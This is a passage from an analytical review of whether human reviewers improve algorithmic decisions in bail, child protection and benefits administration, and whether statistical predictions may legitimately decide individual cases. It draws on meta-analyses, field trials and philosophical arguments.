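As one might expect given all this, people with AI have usually done worse in experiments than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scales, it used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for small samples. Compared with whichever did better alone, people with AI had an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that means a score 2.3 points lower.

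However, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). Which comparison matters depends on whether the law requires an official to decide. If it does, these experiments suggest that AI advice usually helps. If the system could lawfully decide alone, they suggest that adding a person often makes the decisions less accurate.

Much depends on who is better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design:

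| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation shows how much this skill matters, assuming that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that participants keep an answer whenever both are right. Of 100 hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would be right on about 48, the AI on 33 and the person on 15. To reach 69% overall, participants must have chosen the right side in about 29 of those 48 cases, which is little better than tossing a coin and worse than the 33 they would have got right by always siding with the AI. Of 100 bird images, exactly one would be right on about 36, and participants must have chosen correctly on 31 of those.

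Reviewers can do worse than chance when they choose which recommendations to intervene on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

An agency that buys a risk model because it predicts better than its staff should therefore expect staff involvement to lower accuracy, as it did for hotel reviews, unless the staff know something that isn't in the model's data. The experiments predate most of the AI now in use, and AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so human involvement probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

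Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, attribute part of the disappointing result to the design of the experiments. In the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, they found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no chance to learn the right answers. Only 10 of the papers gave participants feedback on outcomes. With feedback, the effect size (g) for the human and AI together, relative to the better of the two alone, was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish whether feedback helps.

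The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its advice, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People can learn from explanations when to trust a system, but only if they find out afterwards whether the advice was right. But the 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this.

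### Remedies

Useful feedback is hard to provide in a benefits office. An officer who suspends payments to someone who owes nothing may learn of the mistake months later, if that person appeals, and may never learn of an overpaid claim they cleared. The agency could instead train officers on old claims that investigators have resolved, and reveal the answer after each one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and guidance on when to override the system. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also asked for such guidance, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

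Some designs have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, but reviewers can still adopt its errors. Everyone in the West Point comparison recorded a judgment first, and members of the public still adopted nearly one in five of the AI's wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists assess each case without the AI first, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Writing down a first judgment may even make people reluctant to accept a good correction. The surest benefit is a record that lets an agency check who changed their mind and whether they were right to.

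Changing what the screen shows has done little on its own. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, displaying the AI's confidence or its reasons made no significant difference, and explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite favours designs that make people verify the output independently. To do so, reviewers need facts that the system has not used. The benefits agency could mark which facts the score already includes, so the officer doesn't count them twice, and give him time to ask the claimant for an explanation. The radiologists' gain from clinical histories supports this approach, though nobody knows whether a phone call to a claimant is as informative as a medical record.

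Telling staff to trust the system more is riskier. Kong and colleagues simulated people who gave the AI the ideal amount of trust and found that accuracy rose by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but hardly at all with a weaker model. More trust could also make some reviewers less accurate, because distrust can offset double-counting.

Another option is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. The findings of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that this could sharpen officers' attention if they are told promptly when they miss a planted error, but that the effect would soon fade, so the agency would have to repeat the tests often. However, officers who are shown too many planted errors might start to reject good advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes earlier experiments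 in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. An agency that uses such tests should therefore count the correct outputs that officers reject as well as the planted errors they catch.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, about four in ten of the AI's recommendations were wrong. No agency would knowingly buy such a system, and a test with so many errors shows little about how closely reviewers check when errors are rare. The sessions were also short. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices. An officer who handles 300 files a day may become careless in ways that a short test can't reveal, but may also learn over the years which kinds of claim the software gets wrong.

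The stakes are also different. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned a few euros for a good choice. An officer who wrongly releases a payment despite a high score has put his name to a decision against the system's warning, whereas one who confirms the suspension can point to the score. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. Accountability could make officers more careful, or they could learn that agreeing with the system is safer for them.

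Most participants in these experiments also worked alone, while an official can ask a colleague for advice and has a supervisor to satisfy. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their professional participants afterwards and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation might tell staff in its procedures to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows wrong advice under such a procedure is obeying instructions, so training in automation bias would not change what he does.

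## Measuring what reviewers add in real agencies

An agency has to compare its reviewers' decisions with those the system would have produced alone to find out whether the reviewers help. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show how many overrides were right.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether review reduces errors. Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 files and override the software 40 times, a rate of 4%. In the first office, the software is wrong in 50 files and 36 of the overrides are correct, so review removes 36 errors and adds 4, leaving 18. In the second, the software is wrong in 100 files, but the officers barely look at them and override almost at random. Only 4 of their overrides are correct, so review removes 4 errors and adds 36, leaving 132. If there are only two possible decisions and both kinds of error are equally serious,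 review helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. New York City's Release Assessment estimates how likely defendants are to return to court. From 2021 to 2023, it recommended release on a simple promise to return for 79% of people charged with a violent felony, but judges ordered this for only 25%, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). Judges must have rejected the recommendation in at least 54% of these cases. They may have thought the tool was wrong about who would return, or they may have considered something else, such as the seriousness of the charge.

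### Outcomes that nobody sees

To tell which overrides were right, an evaluator has to know what would have happened without them. In bail cases this is often impossible. A court sees how defendants behave on release only if it releases them, and the judge being evaluated decides whom to release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) fail, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, but it would have detained 10 of those the judge released and released 10 of those the judge detained. Of the 10 it would have detained, 3 failed, so the other 9 failures were among the 70 people both would release. The algorithm's total is therefore 9 plus the number of the 10 people detained by the judge who would have failed if released. Its failure rate would be 11%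 if none of them failed and 24% if all of them did. The algorithm may be better or worse than the judge, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not show which.

Researchers can't assume that the detained people resemble the released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that wasn't in the algorithm's data. A benefits agency has a different gap in its data, since it rarely learns whether a claim that nobody investigated contained an overpayment. But it can investigate some of those claims, whereas a court can hardly release people at random to see what they do.

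### Human alone, human with AI, AI alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how an experiment can get around much of this problem. It compares decisions made by an official alone, by an official who sees an AI recommendation, and by the AI alone. The difference between the first two measures what the AI adds to the official, and the difference between the last two measures what the official adds to the AI.

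The data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which requires no payment. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, mainly from age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings, while the researchers had it for all of them.

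Random assignment makes the first comparison possible even though nobody can observe needless cash bail directly. Suppose each half contains 1,000 hearings. Without the tool, the judge releases 580 people who stay out of trouble and 200 who are arrested again. With the tool, the figures are 600 and 190. The judge makes 10 fewer false negatives with the tool, which is visible in the records. Because the hearings were divided by chance, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more of them with the tool, so about 20 fewer faced needless cash bail. The tool therefore prevented about 30 errors per 1,000 hearings, although the total number of errors remains unknown.

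This works only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. That would not be true if a judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result. Seeing the tool in one case must also not change how the judge decides the next case without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this more plausible.

The comparison with the AI alone is harder because no court let the PSA decide. The outcome is known when the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, but not when the judge imposed cash bail on someone the PSA would have released. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports 89 cases of the second kind among the 943 hearings without the tool. The researchers calculate what would follow if all or none of these people had been arrested again, which gives a range instead of a single estimate,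 and they narrow it by combining both halves of the experiment. Sometimes the whole range favors one side of the comparison.

In 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, seeing the PSA's recommendation made no statistically significant difference to how often the judge made either type of error. The PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge, with no clear improvement in false negatives. If a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again, the judge performed significantly better than the PSA at the 5% level. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the PSA did not perform significantly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, and it too was harsher than the judge.

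The trial also shows how an override rate can overstate how vigorously a judge reviews recommendations. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 24% of the hearings where it was visible, and disagreed with it in 30% of the hearings where it was not. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so most of the apparent overrides were decisions the judge would have made without seeing it.

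Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results to illustrate their method, since the data were incomplete. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on the whole trial and reach a similar conclusion about the tool's effect. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool were linked to new criminal activity, against 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

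Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at distinguishing high from low risk in Dane County, and that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if released on cash bail. This is a problem for the three-way comparison, which counts releasing someone who is later arrested as an error even if cash bail would not have prevented the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

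### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones, or 18% of all recommendations.

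A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Such an override doesn't show how well she predicts. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, it estimates what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

They use the court's rota to answer this without an experiment. A defendant's judge depended on the shift, so judges working at comparable times saw similar defendants, though some released far more of them than others. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how almost all of that group behaves. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people released, then extend the line to a release rate of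 100%. For all defendants, this gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% (standard error 1.0). Repeating the calculation at different score cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

About 90% of the judges (standard error 6.1) did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people. About 69% of judges (standard error 14.1) did worse than if they had released the same share at random. The people they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the estimated rate if everybody had been released.

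The results depend on extending the line correctly, but the share of underperforming judges is still at least 87% under a more cautious method. Without the rota, the selective labels problem would have made the question unanswerable, because the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98% depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues and were similar to them in experience, politics and demographics. Only a past career in law enforcement predicted performance. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 11.8).

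Judges' performance seems to depend on how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones attached more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became harsher towards unrelated defendants. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points, with no such drop among the better judges.

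These descriptions are only suggestive. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The Dane County results support keeping the judge, while those from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that an algorithm could replace most judges and reduce misconduct. Much of the conflict comes from the threshold. In the Dane County hearings without the tool, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases, and following the PSA would have raised that to 36%. Imposing bail more often tends to mean imposing it needlessly more often. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by giving the algorithm each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so their result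 shows that the PSA was too harsh at its actual threshold, but not that the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk.

This also explains why the relative weight of the two kinds of error matters in one study and not in the other. If the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, whichever releases fewer people who get into trouble must also detain fewer who would have stayed out of it, so it is better on both kinds of error. In Dane County the PSA and the judge released different numbers, so which is better depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a new crime.

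The settings differ too. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its algorithm using data on its own defendants, whereas the PSA is a general tool that seems to have worked poorly in Dane County. The city's judges also had little chance to learn anything extra, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted under five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. The city's results cover 62 judges, whereas *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) points out that an earlier analysis of the Dane County data evaluated only one. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a trial with a single judge can't show whether the others would.

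The city's findings are a serious warning to any court that assumes its judges correct the algorithm, but they don't justify replacing judges elsewhere with a tool that nobody has tested there. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, finds that comparisons between human and algorithmic predictions have given mixed results, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. It also concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

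### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change decisions without giving the official new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but no recommendation for high-risk ones. High risk started at 14 points, so Albright could compare how decisions changed on each side of that cutoff.

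Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels before the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to know that these defendants were low-risk.

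Albright argues that the recommendation made judges less exposed to blame. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when she is lenient and something goes wrong, because nobody can tell whether a detained person would have behaved well. This selective labels problem gives judges a reason to be harsh. Once the legislature had recommended release, it could take some of the blame. The evidence for this is indirect, since judges might have behaved the same way out of respect for the legislature's wishes. Under either explanation, an override rate can fall without anyone becoming more convinced that the system is right.

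### Child protection workers and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores. Hotline staff use the tool's score, from 1 to 20, when deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. After the tool launched in August 2016, the software miscalculated some inputs, often as zero, so some of the displayed scores were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have displayed.

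Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which supports the staff's choices. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where scores triggered a "mandatory" label that staff could disregard only with a supervisor's approval. They still sent an investigator to 57% of the families who had received this label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label.

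The staff could see the correct records, had heard the caller's account, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The study also measures only one kind of error, a displayed score that differs from the one the tool should have shown. Even the corrected score may be wrong about a particular child. Staff showed that they could catch faulty data, which is easier than telling when a correctly calculated 20% risk is misleading.

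Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each new report and could see the score for only some of the families. The trial largely avoided the selective labels problem because its main outcomes came from hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. With the tool, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, and a combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better.

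The improvement did not come from following the score. The tool summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score helped workers concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have alone, but this is less certain because the study had no group of families whose cases the tool decided by itself.

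### Flagged files in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials also manually checked the applications that a model had scored as most likely to be wrong. The tax authority began using the model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, officials weren't told why an application had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as an indicator of risk, and that this was discriminatory. An official who didn't know the reasons for a high score couldn't tell whether nationality had contributed to it.

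Staff in Allegheny County had no explanation of their scores either, yet they corrected many of them. They could also judge the caller's allegation on its own merits. The Dutch official had a file, a warning that something was wrong with it, and strict rules under which a small paperwork mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Anyone who searches a complicated application for faults may well find one, which makes the warning seem justified. To learn whether the warnings meant anything, someone would have had to search randomly chosen applications just as thoroughly.

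The model caused only part of the harm. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also blamed ministers, lawmakers and the courts for a system whose rules left no room for individual circumstances, and better reviewers would still have had to apply those rules.

### A test that an agency could run

A benefits agency could measure its reviewers' contribution with an experiment of its own, in five steps:

1. Before collecting data, define the errors, such as a wrongly suspended payment and a missed overpayment, and decide how serious each is relative to the other. If officers are also there to listen to claimants or explain decisions, measure that separately.
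2. Choose at random which claimants' scores the officers can see, and keep each claimant in the same group if the case comes back. Grimon and Mills did this by household, because drawing lots again for every new report would have exposed more and more of the comparison group to the tool. A few officers could work without scores altogether, in case those who see some scores start to imitate the system.
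3. Record the system's recommendation in every case, including those where officers can't see it, along with the officer's decision and reasons. The hidden recommendations show how often officers would disagree with the system anyway.
4. Have experienced investigators establish the facts in a random sample of claims from each group, including claims that both the officer and the system cleared. The investigators should not know the score or the officer's decision.
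5. Compare the officers alone, the officers with the system and the system alone. Do this once with the system's actual threshold and once with a threshold at which it would suspend as many payments as the officers do, and check whether the results differ between groups of claimants.

The agency can find out with fairly little work whether officers improve on the system. Investigators need to check only the overrides, because a review doesn't change the decision when the officer agrees with the system. If they check 400 randomly chosen overrides and find that 240 were correct, the estimated share of correct overrides is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 65%. The officers are then removing more errors than they add, which is an improvement if both kinds of error are equally serious.

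Testing whether seeing the scores improves the officers' decisions takes far more work. The agency would need about 3,200 fully investigated claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller trial that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

Grading individual officers is even harder. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city handled an average of about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. They could tell that some judges were consistently better, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second. An agency could likewise look for habits that its better officers share, but it would need very many resolved cases before it could fairly tell an officer that their overrides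 do more harm than good.

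## Whether a statistical prediction may decide a person's case

Suppose the benefits agency runs that experiment and finds that its software makes fewer mistakes than its officers. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object to letting a prediction decide whether the woman who cleans offices keeps her payments. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, puts the question of whether to use such a system before questions of bias. Making a system equally accurate for every group does not help if the agency should not be using it at all.

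### Individual justice

Individual justice is the idea that officials should judge people on their own circumstances and not by rules derived from other people's cases. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Reuben Binns traces it to Aristotle, who thought human behaviour too varied for general statements always to judge it rightly. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". As an objection to automated decisions, it can be set out like this:

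1. Rules drawn from past cases will sometimes miss a fact that ought to change the outcome of a new one.
2. An automated system can use only the kinds of fact its designers provided for.
3. People are entitled to a decision that takes account of the relevant facts of their own case.
4. Therefore an automated system should not have the last word.

The textbook chapter gives the example of software that decided who should receive a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered "none" for a person who had no foot. That software applied fixed rules, so the objection is not limited to predictions.

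The best reply comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who points out that nobody can make a prediction about a person without comparing them to others. A skilled driver may resent paying more to insure a red sports car because other owners of such cars have accidents. She can install a device that records her driving, but the insurer can interpret the recordings only by comparing them with those of other drivers, so she is still compared with others, though on more of the relevant facts. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) takes a similar view of a doctor who puts an old but healthy patient on a ventilator. The doctor's decision is individual because she considers the patient's general health as well as his age, although she knows the significance of both only from other patients.

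Human judgment may not be very individual either. In 1943, Sarbin compared a formula with university counsellors' predictions of 162 new students' grades. The formula used only school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had interviews and several other tests, but the formula was slightly more accurate. School rank and the aptitude test accounted for 31% of the variance in the students' grades but 49% of the variance in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had given these two items too much weight and made no systematic use of the other information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees with a handful of cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions.

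The second premise has also weakened. A risk model can't use a letter explaining a person's unusual situation if it has no field for that information, but a language model can read the letter. It may be hard to tell how much the letter affected the result, but the system did not exclude it in advance.

A person still has a claim to have relevant facts considered. Schauer accepts that a decision-maker may ignore facts that would cost more to collect than they are worth. But as the textbook chapter points out, a claimant will often supply them for free, and then the agency saves little by refusing to consider them.

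An accurate prediction can also rest on facts that a person couldn't control. Doctors use a questionnaire called the Opioid Risk Tool to estimate whether a patient will misuse painkillers, and a woman scores higher if she was sexually abused as a child. The tool's author meant it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors use it to refuse treatment. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that people should, where possible, have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing well. A woman who was abused can do nothing to lower that part of her score. The principle applies less strongly when a high score leads to help.

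### One prisoner in a hundred

In a thought experiment, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. The only evidence against Hank, one of the prisoners, is that he was in the yard. The probability that he is guilty is 99%, but most scholars think a court should not convict him. They would accept the testimony of a witness who says he saw Hank attack the guard and who is right in 95% of cases, even though the probability of guilt would then be lower.

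Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, extends the puzzle from punishment to loans, medical examinations and child protection. In a shortened form, his argument is:

1. Whether a person should receive something depends on a fact about them, such as whether a child is being mistreated.
2. A decision-maker must therefore be justified in believing that fact before acting on it.
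3. Purely statistical evidence does not justify a belief about an individual.
4. An algorithm's score is purely statistical evidence.
5. Therefore an agency should not decide on a score alone.

Philosophers defend the third premise in several ways. One is that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If Hank were innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, but the figure of 99% would be the same. Martin Smith argues that a mistake by the witness would need an explanation, such as poor light or a grudge, while Hank turning out to be the innocent prisoner would not, because one of the prisoners had to be innocent.

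David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher reply by asking which of two legal systems people would choose for their own children. Courts in the first rely only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards, while courts in the second convict fewer innocent people. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher would choose the second, and it is hard to disagree. Holm considers a country with too few eye specialists, where software would decide which diabetic patients should see one. His argument seems to forbid this, which he finds hard to accept. He therefore treats the argument as one reason against relying on scores, which greater accuracy or efficiency can outweigh.

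His fourth premise is also too broad. The eye software examines an image of the patient's own retina, which would probably look different if he didn't have the disease. That makes it more like the witness than the count of prisoners. A score built from a claimant's age, address and irregular hours is much more like the count of prisoners, because those would be the same whether or not she had declared her pay.

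How far the objection applies in public administration depends on what the agency's action implies about the person. An inspector who visits a restaurant because of its high risk score needs to believe only that the kitchen is worth checking, not that it is dirty. The same is true of an audit, so the second premise fails for both. A long or public investigation, though, can come close to an accusation. When an agency decides to recover an overpayment, it asserts that the woman was overpaid, and often that she was at fault.

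The objection to deciding a person's case by statistical prediction applies to benefits as well as to blame. If the law gives income support to anyone who earns less than 1,400 euros, an agency that refuses an applicant because similar people usually earn more has not found out whether she qualifies. But if the law offers extra help to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, eligibility itself depends on a probability, so a good prediction is the right kind of evidence.

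In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) sees no obvious objection to the state using evidence about a population to make a forecast, as in bail decisions, but he does see a difficulty when the state uses it to establish a past fact in order to hold someone responsible. If claimants with the same profile face the same penalty whether or not they declared their pay, the penalty gives them no reason to declare it. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that most government uses of machine learning are forecasts. Overpayment scores are hard to classify under this distinction because they are usually called predictions but concern something that has already happened.

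### Equally accurate models that disagree

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work the textbook chapter describes, distinguish two meanings of "arbitrary". An agency may apply its criteria inconsistently, or there may be no good reason for the criteria, even if the agency applies them consistently. Probabilistic systems can be arbitrary in both ways.

Suppose two models each make the wrong yes-or-no decision on 100 of 1,000 claims, and 60 of these errors are on the same claims. Each model is then wrong on 40 claims that the other gets right, so they give different results for 80 people. Overall accuracy gives the agency no reason to prefer either model, yet its choice settles those 80 cases. If people are entitled to the same treatment unless there is a reason to treat them differently, all 80 have a complaint, including the 40 whose claims the chosen model decides correctly, because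 they owe that result partly to luck.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Lum and others on models that predict missed court dates. The estimates for individuals were so uncertain that defendants with the same true risk could end up in very different risk groups.

Two runs of a language model on the same file can disagree. If 70% of runs return "eligible", two runs will contradict each other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Taking the majority of five runs raises the chance of "eligible" to about 84%, so roughly one in six such claimants would still be refused by chance. Fixing the random numbers used in each run would make the answer consistent, but it would still depend on which numbers the operator happened to choose.

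Officials also disagree with one another, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. But an agency can compare several models before using any of them, find the 80 disputed claims and gather more facts about them. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason not to treat a single score as the only possible answer, though it does little to justify returning to unaided officials. Such disagreement matters more in government than in banking because a rejected borrower can try another lender, while a benefits claimant usually has only one agency.

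Wang and colleagues propose partial lotteries for some scarce goods. The institution sets a minimum standard and then chooses at random among everyone who meets it, acknowledging that nobody can reliably predict who is best. Agencies can apply the same idea to near-ties. Suppose a food inspectorate can visit 50 restaurants. Thirty score clearly higher than the rest, and the next 40 score either 19% or 21%, a gap smaller than the model's margin of error. The inspectorate could visit the 30 and draw lots for the other 20 places, giving each of the 40 an even chance.

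A lottery among restaurants with close scores discards some evidence about which are riskier, but the loss is small. If the difference is real and half of the 40 restaurants have each score, visiting the 20 riskier ones would uncover 4.2 violations on average, against 4.0 with the lottery. The lottery also spreads the burden of inspection. A model that never changes may select the same restaurant every year, whereas the chance of an even draw selecting it five years in a row is about 3%.

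Lotteries suit inspections and scarce programme places, where the agency can't choose everyone. They are unsuitable for entitlements, such as income support that the law grants to everyone below an income limit, because drawing lots among doubtful claims would deny money to some people who have a right to it. Wang and colleagues also doubt that lotteries suit bail decisions, where equal treatment has a stricter meaning.

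### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. The term doesn't cover software that applies hand-written eligibility rules. It also doesn't cover software that predicts crime by area, because that software doesn't make decisions about individuals.

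Their argument starts from the claims that developers make. The public has accepted these systems because they are supposed to be accurate, fair and efficient. If they can't meet those claims, the agencies using them exceed the power that the public has entrusted to them. Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws that they think no technical repair can remove without giving up what makes the method attractive:

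- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tuition won't keep her.
- The data may measure the wrong thing. A health programme used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their need for care, although people with poor access to doctors cost less.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detain too many people.
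- Many social outcomes are hard to predict. A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Error rates can differ between groups in ways that better software can't fully remove.
- A real chance to contest decisions requires explanations and staff, which uses up much of the promised saving.
- People adapt to the measure. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since younger patients would have had a better chance of a transplant.

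Past treatment can also distort a model's predictions. One hospital prediction model scored patients with asthma as less likely to have to return. They did better because doctors were more likely to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that used the score to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

To test how common the flaws are, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible examples and examined eight important ones. They report evidence of every flaw in every system, but their table lists that evidence as concrete for only 22 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, and as partial or circumstantial for the rest. They attribute this largely to developers' secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but missing information can't show that a flaw exists. They also chose the eight systems for their importance, so we can infer little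 from them about how a carefully designed system would fare.

In the Colorado child protection trial, injuries fell when staff could see a score. This suggests that the first flaw is avoidable, at least when staff who know about the new allegation make the decision, but it doesn't support letting the score decide alone.

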